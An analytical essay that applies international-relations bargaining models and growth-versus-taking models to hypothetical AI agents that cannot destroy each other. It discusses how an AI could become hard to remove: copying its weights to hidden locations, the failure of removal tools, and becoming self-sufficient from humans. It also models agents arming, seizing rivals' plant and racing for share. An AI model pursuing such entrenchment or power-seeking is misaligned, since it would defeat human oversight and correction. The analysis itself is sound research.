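# Competition for growth and resource share between AI systems that cannot destroy each other

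## What indestructible AI rivals could still compete for

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals on its own, for instance by running software, buying things or directing machines. Companies and states may one day build several very capable agents with conflicting goals, each holding large amounts of computing power ("compute"), energy and industrial plant. This section assumes that none of these agents could destroy another, so it sets aside the obvious fear that one would do so, or would strike first to avoid being destroyed.

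An agent is indestructible if no rival can destroy or cripple it without losing more than it gains. Two indestructible agents have no reason to fight a war of annihilation, but they may still seek the same metals, chip factories and, eventually, sunlight. An agent's resource share is the fraction of all usable compute, energy or matter that it controls, so a larger share for one agent always means a smaller share for the rest. Would agents that cannot destroy each other race for share instead, and could the slower one fall so far behind that it never mattered again?

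### What would make an agent hard to destroy

Copying is the simplest protection. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres at once. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a model in a single rack is fragile, but a system that stores its data redundantly across many machines keeps working when some of them fail, and a defender can never be sure they have found every fragment. But the paper adds that running a large model across scattered machines is technically hard. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined drastic ways to remove an AI that had already spread around the world and concluded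 that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably.

Vermeer's scenario makes the large assumption that an AI can function without human maintainers. An AI stored on a disk can't run until somebody supplies a working computer and power. Chips fail and buildings decay over decades, so to remain indestructible, an AI must also be able to repair and rebuild them, using its own machines or people who remain willing to help.

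In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to go on making copies of itself if every human died. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the capabilities for this, but thought it more likely than not within ten years. When the two debated in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance within twenty years at under 10%, with a median guess of fifty years. They differ mainly over robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited mostly by poor software, and that software improves quickly. Lee points to robots' hands, durability and repair costs, and to the unwritten know-how of the people who keep chip factories running.

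Today's AI systems are far from indestructible, because they depend on data centres and power supplies at known addresses. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third facility, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explained that an attacker does not need to hit the server halls, because the cooling and power equipment outside them is exposed. Nearby copies did not help much. Cloud companies divide a region into separate sites that back each other up, but the strikes knocked out two of the three sites in the Emirates at the same time, according to TeleGeography's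 *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers with copies on another continent would have been better placed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds on this fragility, describing a form of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage the project. It compares this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The threat of sabotage would not work against an indestructible agent.

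Fear of the consequences can also protect a target that would be easy to destroy. Destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, and states have mostly kept sabotage for wartime. This protection is weaker than dispersal because it depends on politics and can disappear within a week. Gulf data centres, for example, lost it when war broke out.

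### Three degrees of security

An agent that cannot be destroyed can still lose nearly everything it has. Its security can be divided into the security of the agent itself, of what it holds, and of its access to unclaimed resources.

**Secure survival** means only that the agent will continue to exist. An agent might have copies of its weights in a hundred hidden places but keep its data centres and mines where a rival's forces could capture them. If the rival took this hardware, the agent would survive much as a government in exile does. Each side would therefore still arm, guard its plant and watch for a chance to seize the other's, and growth would matter partly because it would let a side build more weapons.

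**Secure holdings** means that a rival also cannot gain by seizing or wrecking what the agent already has. The usual cause would be defence dominance, where technology makes holding something much easier than taking it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the long-run effects of AI, observes that defence dominance has never lasted. Castles and trenches each favoured the defender until attackers found ways to overcome them. But the essay suggests that advanced technology might make defence dominance permanent, perhaps because star systems are so hard to conquer. In that case, it says, the first allocation of resources would matter enormously, since whoever got something could keep it.

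AI systems whose holdings are safe can still compete for unclaimed resources, which are almost all the resources there are. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A rival could therefore take nearly all the energy in the solar system without touching anything another system owns on Earth.

One AI system could also block another's access to resources. Jordan Stone's essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers rival Dyson swarms, which are very large numbers of solar collectors orbiting a star. One builder could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade another's. The owner of the outer swarm would lose energy even if nobody fired at its collectors or seized them. Whether that counts as an attack on the owner's holdings depends on whether it had a right to the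 light or only to the collectors. Such disputes can also lead to force. The Space Review describes a Chinese presentation, obtained by journalists, that called SpaceX's Starlink satellites a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons to shoot them down faster than the company could replace them.

**Secure access** means that no rival can block the agent from reaching unclaimed resources, but it does not guarantee the agent any particular amount. If the rule is finders keepers, a rival that arrives first may leave nothing, and a first-mover advantage (a benefit from starting earlier that a later starter cannot easily make up) can decide the outcome. If the parties auction star systems, another possibility that Forethought raises, the richest bidder does best, so each party has a reason to grow beforehand. Only reserving a portion for each agent would remove the race to claim resources. Even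 then, the agents could compete over technology, terms of trade, or how quickly each develops its own portion.

### Growth and share

An agent's growth rate is the percentage by which its resources increase in a year. Suppose two agents start with 100 units each. One grows at 10% a year and the other at 20%, and they never take anything from each other.

| Year | Slower agent | Faster agent | Slower agent's share |
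|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 259 | 619 | 30% |
| 20 | 673 | 3,834 | 15% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 910,044 | 1.3% |

After ten years the slower agent is 2.6 times as rich as it was, but its share has fallen from 50% to about 30%. Much depends on whether the agent cares about its wealth or its share. Its absolute gain is 159 units, but its relative gain is minus 360, because the rival gained 360 units more. The ratio between the two agents' wealth doubles roughly every eight years for as long as the difference in growth rates lasts.

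It might not last. The slower agent could copy the faster one's methods, or both could run into physical limits. Had both grown at the same rate, whatever that rate was, the shares would have stayed at half each. (If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, even an equal start on equal terms is unstable, because any small lead widens.)

Both agents in the table gain units, but one agent's gain in share is exactly the other's loss, so competition for share is constant-sum (the total is fixed). The best action for gaining units can be the opposite of the best action for gaining share. Forethought gives the example of a government that leads in AI and stops its companies from selling the technology abroad. The ban lowers the country's own output but also slows everyone else's progress, so the country's fraction of future world output goes up. A government that cared only about absolute gains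 would have no economic reason for such a ban.

By year 50 the slower agent is 117 times richer than at the start but holds only about one eightieth of all resources. This is marginalisation, a fall in share so large that an agent survives but no longer affects outcomes. No particular percentage marks the threshold. An agent with 10% of all resources might be marginal if everything goes to the highest bidder, but an agent with 1% is not marginal if it can veto how the parties divide new resources.

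Marginalisation can be temporary, but it becomes permanent through lock-in, a point after which some feature of the future, such as who holds which resources, is very unlikely to change. Forethought takes its account of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who define it by a drop in uncertainty, from many possible outcomes for that feature to only a few likely ones. The world can keep changing after lock-in. For example, star systems might change hands by trade or gift for millions of years, but their final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

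### Two expectations

Some expect rivalry to move from attack to growth. If an agent's share of resources decides whether it can outbid others, reach unclaimed resources first and make others consider its wishes, then an agent that ignores its share gives up influence over the future, even if it is safe from attack. A commenter on Stone's essay argued that every party with self-replicating industry would race to expand as fast as possible, and compared waiting a year to begin to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a related worry that "locust-like" value systems, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, could out-compete those that give weight to beauty or to preventing suffering. On this view, even agents that do not care about rank have to behave somewhat as if they did.

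Rivalry might instead fade. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains when force is a usable option, and a neighbour's growing wealth is alarming chiefly because it can buy an army. Without force, the slower agent in the table has just become much richer. If its goals need a certain amount of energy and it has that amount safely, a rival with eighty times as much does it no harm. It could trade with the rival and benefit from the rival's inventions. In a faint present-day parallel, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. Their advice concerns a world full of dangers, though, and they do not claim that a rival's lead would be harmless.

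Specifying how secure the agents are resolves part of the disagreement. The case for fading rivalry is weak if only survival is secure, because a richer rival can still take the agent's hardware. It is stronger if holdings are safe, and strongest if each agent also has a portion of new resources that no rival can claim. Three disputes remain even then. The first is about whether security would last. If defences can fail as castles did, a rival may later turn today's growth into force, and an agent that plans for millions of years has to take that seriously. The second is about how wealth gives power without violence, through prices, votes or control of a technology that others need. The third is about what the agents want. An agent whose goals need only a modest amount of energy can ignore a rival's expansion, but every star a rival takes is a loss to an agent that wants as much of the universe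 as possible arranged in a particular way.

Nobody can settle these disputes by observation, because no indestructible agent exists. Bargaining theory and growth models can show what follows from rivals' goals and opportunities, but the theorist has to assume the goals. Physical estimates put limits on how fast an agent could claim the solar system or other stars, but they cannot show whether it would want to. Historical rivals had a great deal at stake, but conquest or bankruptcy could have destroyed almost any of them. Laboratory experimenters can remove the option of attack and watch whether players still pay to get ahead, but the players are people competing for small sums, or language models that learned from human writing and may be repeating human habits. The current contest for chips and electricity involves real AI systems, but people make the main decisions, laws can restrain them,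 and drones can still attack the data centres.

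## Why a rival's gains would matter if it cannot attack

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s over whether a state should turn down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more. Both sides start from anarchy, meaning only that no authority above states can enforce their promises. Realists think anarchy forces states to watch each other's gains. Neoliberal institutionalists think states mostly look at their own gains, and that treaties and international bodies can help them cooperate by exposing and punishing cheats. The argument is useful here because much of it was about what a state that gets richer can do to one that doesn't.

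### Turning down a profitable deal

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, put the realist position into a formula. A state values a deal at

V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Between enemies k is large. Between allies it is small, though Grieco thought it never quite reached zero.

Suppose a deal is worth 3 units to A and 5 to B, and k is the weight each places on the gap between their gains. A values the deal at 3 − 2k, which is 3 if A ignores the gap (k = 0) and 1 at k = 1. Once k exceeds 1.5, the value is negative and A refuses, giving up 3 units to deny B 5. B values the deal at 5 + 2k because it comes out ahead, so it wants the deal more as the rivalry grows.

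Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will move ahead of them, whether or not they want to be first themselves. He took the reason from the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" because a partner that takes two thirds of the gains may use the surplus to damage or destroy them. An agent that nobody can destroy or cripple has much less reason to fear this. But Waltz also wrote that states can safely pursue tranquillity, profit and power only once their survival is assured. A secure agent might therefore relax, or it might start to compete for power in earnest.

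Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains relatively more, but Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula often gives a different answer. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state accepts even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens after a refusal. A state threatened with destruction will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more, because the alternative is worse. The alternative matters for AI agents too. If B can buy the same machinery from someone else, or build it a year later, A has given up its 3 units for little benefit.

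The side that gains more can also make a lopsided deal acceptable by sharing some of its gains. If B gives A one of its 5 units, each side gains 4, and A accepts the deal whatever the value of A's k. Grieco noted that Norway became more favorable to a proposed Nordic economic union in the late 1960s partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

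### The cost of fighting

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) assumes that states want only absolute gains, whereas Grieco had made concern about a rival's gains part of what states want. Any such concern in Powell's model has to come from the constraints states face, above all from whether force is worth using. In outline, the states first choose whether to cooperate economically. They can then fight, and the gains from cooperation affect who is likely to win. A state that looks ahead therefore considers what its partner will do with the gains.

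As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose A and B start with 10 units each and consider the same deal, which would leave A with 13 and B with 15. Afterwards, either may attack. The winner takes everything the two hold, and each side loses c units by fighting, whether or not it wins.

Without the deal, the two are equally strong, so an attacker has an even chance of ending up with 20 and expects 10 − c on average, where c is the cost of fighting. Neither attacks. With the deal, suppose that B's lead gives it a three in four chance of winning 28. B then expects 21 − c if it attacks and has 15 if it stays at peace, so it attacks whenever c is less than 6.

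| Outcome (averages, where there is a war) | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, no attack | 10 | 10 |
| Deal, no attack | 13 | 15 |
| Deal, then B attacks; fighting costs each side 2 | 5 | 19 |
| Deal, then B attacks; fighting costs each side 7 | 0 | 14 |

If fighting uses up 2 units, B would attack after the deal. A foresees this and refuses, keeping its 10 units. If fighting uses up 7, B does better to keep its 15 units in peace, so A can accept the deal and end up with 13. A wants the same thing in both cases, but someone who saw only its decisions might conclude that it cared about relative gains in the first case and absolute gains in the second.

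In a later review, *Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1994) allowed that Grieco's formula might be read as a "reduced form", a shorthand for reasoning of this kind, though he doubted that Grieco meant it that way. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Miller (2025) concludes that scholars should explain how much a state cares about relative gains rather than assume it.

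Powell's result closely fits indestructible agents, which are protected because attacking them is unprofitable. If attacking an agent's holdings is just as unprofitable, the agent is in the last row of the table, where the threat of attack is not credible and the 3 units are worth taking. In that case, the main realist reason for fearing a rival's gains no longer applies.

Indestructibility helps cooperation in another way. The standard model of mistrust is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. In Miller's version, each player loses 5 per round if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate. Players who expect to meet again can have good reason to cooperate. Miller objects that this reasoning fails if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no second round, but indestructible agents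 can count on one. However, if a division of resources will last for millions of years, each side has a reason to hold out for better terms, so they may take a long time to agree.

Grieco accepted part of Powell's argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, he called Powell's model constructive but argued that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's result addresses the fear of force, but it does not rule out every other reason for wanting a rival to have less.

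### More rivals, and the price of an armed peace

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but has less effect when there are more. Adding a third agent, C, to the example shows one reason. Suppose C takes no part in the deal and A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. B gains 5 and C gains nothing, so their average is 2.5. A gains 3, which is more than that average, so it accepts the deal however large its k is. Refusing would also be risky, because B could offer C the same terms.

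This depends on A worrying about B and C equally. If B accounts for more than 60% of A's concern, the weighted gain of A's rivals exceeds 3, and a large enough k can again block the deal. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not use the assumptions Grieco disputed. But Snidal did expect relative gains to affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The same would be true of AI agents. Twenty agents of similar size would have little reason to refuse lopsided deals with one another, while two dominant agents among many minor ones might behave much like the original pair.

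Without a government above them, states can spend heavily on arms even if they never go to war. James Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Weapons deter attack, and they also help the better-armed state get its way more often in other disputes. The two states can agree to limit their arms, but only to a point, because a sudden attack becomes tempting when either side has too few weapons. They therefore keep buying weapons that they may never use. The equivalent for AI agents would be using compute and metal to guard their industrial plant instead of building more of it.

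How much AI agents would have to spend to stay safe depends on how easy it is to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose their arms and whether to attack. In the model, welfare follows a U shape as attack gets easier. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter attack, and worst somewhere in the middle. For AI agents, this means a partial move away from strong defence could leave them worse off even if no war followed, because each side would have to spend much more to stay safe.

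The chance of a future war can also make a state refuse trade. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, studied two countries that are at peace now but know they may fight later. Each divides its current income between consumption, saving and arms. Savings provide resources for the future, and arms determine who gets them if there is a conflict. Trade raises both countries' current incomes, but the smaller country gains more in proportion to its size and spends a larger share of its extra income on arms. In effect, it prepares to take some of what its more prudent rival has saved.

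In this model, only the larger country refuses to trade, and only when the difference in size is great enough. Otherwise both countries trade despite the danger. Numerical analysis by Garfinkel and colleagues suggests that the larger country is more inclined to refuse when conflict is more likely. They point to Britain, which was explicitly preparing for a possible war with Germany by 1912 but kept trading with it until the war began, partly because the government believed that Britain gained substantially in absolute terms.

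If the probability of conflict were zero, arms would be useless and both countries would take the extra income. So the concern about relative gains in this model comes from possible future conflict, as Powell's result would suggest. The model also implies that a leading AI agent that expected conflict might be the one to cut off trade, and a slower agent would then lose one of its ways of catching up.

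### A fixed total that both want

A rival's wealth can hurt even if the rival never uses force. Miller argues, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that when two sides divide a fixed good, every gain is relative because one side can gain only if the other loses. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India accepted less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. Grieco's k makes no difference in a pure division like this. If one side's gain V is the other's loss, the formula becomes V(1 + 2k), which is positive whenever V is positive. A state that doesn't care about relative gains will therefore bargain over the border just as one that does.

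A trade that makes both sides richer can still leave one of them with a smaller share of resources divided later. Suppose that A and B are completely safe from attack and that 100 unclaimed star systems will go to them in proportion to their wealth, perhaps because wealth buys ships or wins auctions. Without the trade, each has 10 units of wealth and will get 50 systems. With it, A has 13 units and B has 15, so A will get about 46 systems. A gains 3 units but loses between three and four systems, so it should refuse the trade if it values a system at more than about 0.84 of a unit.

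A wants star systems, and B will use its money to take some of them. A does not otherwise mind B being richer, and it does not fear B. This competition for resources is the strongest reason to think that rivalry could continue without attack, because it does not require either system to value winning for its own sake. The reasoning in the bargaining models supports this, given two further assumptions.

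A deal that enriches B more than A can hurt A if the richer agent can claim more unclaimed systems. If a treaty reserves 50 systems for each agent, B's extra wealth takes nothing from A, and the deal is safe for A. A may also benefit from the deal if there is a third competitor. If A, B and C each start with 10 units and C stays out of the deal, A's share of all wealth rises from 33.3% to 34.2%, so A wins more of the unclaimed systems.

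The other assumption is that A still wants more after it has a great deal. Lieshout assumes that states value each additional unit of a good less than the one before. An agent with modest goals might not care whether it has 46 star systems or 50, in which case it would take the deal. So the question of whether the total is fixed cannot be separated from how much each agent wants.

### Doubt that the protection will last

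An agent that is safe today may not be confident that it will stay safe. In Garfinkel and colleagues' model, countries arm during peace if there is any positive probability of future conflict. This does not imply that any doubt about future safety is enough to stop trade.

The figures from the table show how much A would have to doubt the defences before it should refuse the deal. Suppose fighting would take only 2 units from each side, but strong defences currently make attack pointless. After the deal A has 13 units, or an average of 5 if the defences fail and B attacks. If the chance of this is q, A expects 13 − 8q units. It has 10 without the deal, so it should refuse only if q is above 37.5%.

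Even a small yearly risk could produce that much doubt, because these agents might exist for a very long time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each year compounds to 37.5% in about 470 years, and defence has never kept its advantage for good (see the previous section). An agent that expected to live for millions of years and cared about the distant future as much as the present might therefore act much like an insecure state.

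There are good reasons to discount this argument. It depends on a small lead today still deciding a war centuries from now, even though either side could overtake the other many times before then. The 3 units that A gives up could also have grown, and A could have used them to build better defences. Lieshout's states, like most agents in economic models, also value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it, so a loss in 470 years might hardly matter to them. A follower has the most reason to worry about a leader's growth when the defences look temporary and the lead looks permanent, even if the leader can't harm it now.

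The models support the claim that doubt leads to rivalry. The amount of doubt is an added assumption, and it depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

### Holdings and routes that force can still reach

Powell's result concerns whether an agent gains by using force, and an agent can gain that way without destroying anybody. Suppose each agent in the table has 2 units hidden where no rival will ever find them, so both are certain to survive. After the deal they hold 28 units in total, of which 24 are open to capture. B expects to keep its own 2 and win three quarters of the 24, for a total of 20, minus what it uses up in fighting. It will attack if fighting uses up less than 5 units, compared with 6 when nothing was hidden.

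Guaranteed survival hardly changes the calculation. If fighting uses up 3, B still expects 17 from a war and 15 from peace. War would leave A with 5 on average, so A refuses the deal, as an ordinary state would. The models clearly support this reason to fear a rival's gains, and it requires no new assumption about what the agents want. It only requires that their factories, mines and solar collectors be easier to take than the agents are to kill, which is plausible for an AI with hidden copies.

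The outcome of one dispute may also affect the next. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that divide territory in successive periods, where the current division determines each side's odds of winning a war in the next period. A state that gives up territory may lose some of its ability to defend the rest. An AI agent would face the same problem if it gave up a mine that supplied its defences, so it would have reason to fight over things worth little in themselves.

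Access to unclaimed resources is harder to fit into these models, since a rival can block it without attacking existing property. Fearon's 2018 model comes close, because in it military strength helps a state get its way in disputes short of war. A stronger agent might send a fleet to the best asteroids and dare the other to move it. Whether growth gives an agent this kind of strength depends on how easily a weaker agent can get past the fleet or go somewhere else. If space is large and has many good sites, blocking them all would take a lot of resources. Blocking could be much easier close to the Sun, where collectors compete for the same light.

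### Agents that want to be ahead

An agent might also value rank or share for its own sake. In that case k is part of its preferences, so making the agent more secure will not lower k. An agent with k = 2 values the deal at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses it, even if B has no weapons and is on the far side of the galaxy.

Grieco allowed that some states might be "negative altruists", which like to see others do worse, but his realist argument depended only on fear. His opponent Robert Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only when states pursued "positional goods" such as status, which lose their value if everybody has them. None of the models discussed here explains why an AI agent would want such goods, so that desire has to be assumed. The assumption matters because it produces rivalry however secure the agents are.

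An AI system might value being ahead of its rivals for its own sake. Some people will pay to stay ahead of others, and AI systems learn from human writing. A company or government could also instruct its agent to beat a particular competitor. An agent that wants a higher rank would behave differently from one that wants a larger share. If an agent cares only about being first, being second is equally bad whether its rival has 15 units or 1,500, so if it can't catch up, it may as well take any deal that benefits it. If the same agent is first, it may refuse deals with a close follower but trade freely with a distant one.

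An agent that cares about its share never reaches that point, because it loses share whenever its rival grows faster. The deal in the example reduces its share from 50% to 46%, and if it cared enough about share, it would refuse 3 units, or even 3 million, to prevent that. Two such agents would be in a constant-sum contest because of their preferences, even in a universe with plenty for both.

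## Models of the choice between growing and taking share

An agent that wants more resources can enlarge the total or take a larger share of what already exists, but effort put into one can't go into the other. Suppose two AI agents depend on the same chip factories and split the output evenly. Either could help build another factory, which would give both more chips, or put the same effort into winning a larger share of the current output.

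Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, modeled two such agents facing this choice in every period, forever. They found that growth stops and the agents contest their shares from then on, no matter how much they care about the future.

### Two agents and one pie

In each period, both agents choose at the same time whether to grow or take. Growing adds ω units to the common pie, while taking adds κ to the agent's own share at the other's expense. If both try to take, they block each other and the shares do not change. An agent can therefore always defend its share by trying to take, but it then cannot grow the pie in that period.

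Let s be A's share and P the size of the pie. Let a be 1 if A grows and 0 if it takes, and let b be the same for B. The law of motion is

new s = s + κ(b − a)

new P = P + ω(a + b)

with s kept between 0 and 1. A then receives s × P for the period and B receives the rest.

If B grows, A can grow too and receive s(P + 2ω), or take and receive (s + κ)(P + ω). Taking is better by κ(P + ω) − sω. That is, A gains a fraction κ of the pie but loses its share of the ω units that it could have added. The difference is exactly the same if B takes, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Setting it to zero gives the condition: A adds to the pie only while

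P < ω(s/κ − 1).

With equal shares (s = 1/2), κ = 1/8 and ω = 1, the threshold is 3. Suppose the pie starts at 1.5.

| A's choice | B's choice | A receives if the pie is 1.5 | A receives if the pie is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | Grow | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Take | Grow | 1.56 | 2.81 |
| Grow | Take | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| Take | Take | 0.75 | 1.75 |

When the pie is 1.5, A and B each do better by growing, whatever the other does. Both grow, and the pie reaches 3.5. Now each does better by taking, so they block each other, and each receives 1.75 instead of the 2.75 it would have received if both had grown again. Growth has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the pie stays at 3.5 forever. *When Growth leads to Zero-Sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2026), a later version of the paper, describes the stopping point as inefficiently low. If both agents had kept growing for ten more periods,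 each would have been receiving 11.75.

### Why patience does not help

Patient players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats. The threat fails here because an agent that takes share can keep it by defending it in every later period. The victim can refuse to grow total resources any further, but it cannot recover the share it lost.

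The temptation to grab also grows with the pie, because a successful grab wins a fraction κ of it, while cooperation always adds 2ω per period. If the agents value each period at 99% of the one before, joint growth becomes impossible once the pie in the example exceeds 795 units, because the amounts the two could secure by grabbing then add up to more than endless cooperation could produce.

The agents stop at 3.5, far short of a pie of 795, because they can reason backwards. At the last size below the limit, both know that a contest will follow whatever they do now, so neither can promise future cooperation in return for restraint. Agent A therefore compares the two positions it could hold from then on. Because it would hold either position forever, its patience multiplies both values by the same factor and cancels out, which leaves the one-period condition. The same argument applies at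 the next size down, and so on until the pie is below 3. In the example, an agent that grabs at 3.5 receives 2.81 in every later period, compared with 2.75 if it grows alongside its rival.

### Unequal starting shares

An agent with a small share receives little of what it adds to the pie, so it starts taking share sooner. If A begins with seven eighths of the pie in the example, its threshold is 6 and B's is 0, so B takes share from the start while A grows the pie.

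| Period | Pie | A's share | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 87.5% | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 75% | 1.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 62.5% | 2.19 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A could stop B at any time by defending, but it doesn't, because while A owns most of the pie, a new unit is worth more to it than the share it loses. A's income rises throughout, even as its share falls from seven eighths to a half. After the third period both agents contest their shares and growth ends. The pie ends up one unit larger than in the case with equal shares, but it takes three periods to reach its final size instead of one.

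The smaller agent does not always catch up completely. If the pie starts at 4.5 and A again has seven eighths of it, A adds one unit and then begins to defend, with its share at 75%. Delgado-Vega and Lee connect this pattern to what the economist Mancur Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

This is the opposite of marginalisation. The smaller agent gains because it can take from a larger one that is busy growing, and without that ability it could not catch up in this way.

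### Assumptions that change the result

The result depends heavily on how easy it is to take share. Halving κ to 1/16 raises the threshold from 3 to 7. As κ approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, and both agents keep growing. This agrees with Powell's finding that a rival's gains matter much less when using force is not worthwhile.

A constant κ also means that a single grab takes an eighth of the total, however large the total is. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that growth still stops if κ falls slowly as the total grows, for instance with its square root. But if a grab takes a fixed number of units, such as one mine or one orbit, its value does not rise with the total and growth can continue.

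Exponential growth matters just as much. In the main model, each effort adds the same amount whatever the size of the pie. If each agent that chooses growth instead enlarges the pie by a percentage r, the benefit of growing keeps pace with the benefit of taking. With equal shares and κ = 1/8, even agents that care only about the present will grow a pie of any size if r is above one third. For more patient agents, which value each period at 90% of the one before, the threat of a permanent contest can sustain joint growth at r = 2%, though not at 1%.

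Delgado-Vega and Lee doubt that exponential growth is realistic, citing research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find. Exponential growth is more plausible for machines that copy themselves, at least until they run short of energy or materials. A known limit to growth could bring the problem back, because the agents could reason backwards from the day they expected to reach it. In the main model, capping the size of the pie does not change where the contest begins.

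If a contest also destroys part of the pie, the threat of one is stronger and may keep both agents cooperating and growing. With κ = 1/8 and the same 90% weight on the future, Delgado-Vega and Lee's proof that growth must stop holds for losses of up to about 1.4% of the pie per period. If contests are much more destructive than that, growth can continue. Indestructible agents may therefore lack a threat that would keep more fragile ones cooperating.

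Growth stops at the same point even if one agent is more patient than the other. Delgado-Vega and Lee also give an example in which cooperation still fails even though agents can divide their effort between growing and defending.

Their real-world evidence is suggestive. Between 1914 and 1940, while the cigarette market was taking off, companies mostly advertised in ways that built demand for the whole industry, but by the 1960s they were trying to take each other's customers. This fits the model, but also the simpler explanation that they had run out of new smokers to attract. A better case is the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights organisation. It received resources from the Kennedy administration in 1961, and members who disagreed about its direction then came into serious conflict. Growth preceded conflict, as in the model, though one organisation is not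 enough to show how often this happens.

### Contests that leave several rivals standing

Delgado-Vega and Lee's model gives each agent a perfect defence. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when rivals can coexist without one. In his model, each rival divides its effort between producing with the resources it has and fighting to seize or defend resources. Hirshleifer found that this coexistence lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and every rival has enough income to remain viable. Otherwise it collapses into disorder or gives way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

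A standard formula, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out in a survey of the field, shows what diminishing returns mean here. If A has x units of arms and B has y, A's chance of winning is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. Suppose A has twice as many arms as B. Its chance of winning is 59% if m is 1/2, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. When m is low, a poorer rival can keep a foothold. When m is high, a modest lead in arms wins most of what is at stake, and the winner can use it to buy more arms.

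Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the defender has an advantage. Suppose the defender wins 90% of the time when both sides have equal arms. If the attacker has twice as many arms, the defender still wins 82% of the time when m is 1, but only 53% when m is 3. A strong defence may therefore not be enough if a lead in arms is very decisive.

An indestructible agent meets Hirshleifer's condition about income in one sense, since it survives even if it loses nearly everything else. His other condition concerns how decisive contests are. If the agent's holdings are exposed and contests are decisive, the likely result is a hierarchy in which the loser still exists but has little influence. If contests are indecisive, several rivals could keep sharing the same resources, although each would have to keep devoting some of its own to arms.

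### When a longer future makes conflict worse

Patience made no difference to the agents with a common pie, but it can increase waste when resources won now help an agent win more later. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, analysed a conflict that unfolds over time and found that agents waste more when they value the future more, when resources can grow faster, when they start with more and when fighting is more effective. An agent that plans far ahead gives more weight to later gains, so it has a stronger reason to fight now. AI agents with long horizons and fast-growing industry would be in this position if they could take resources from each other.

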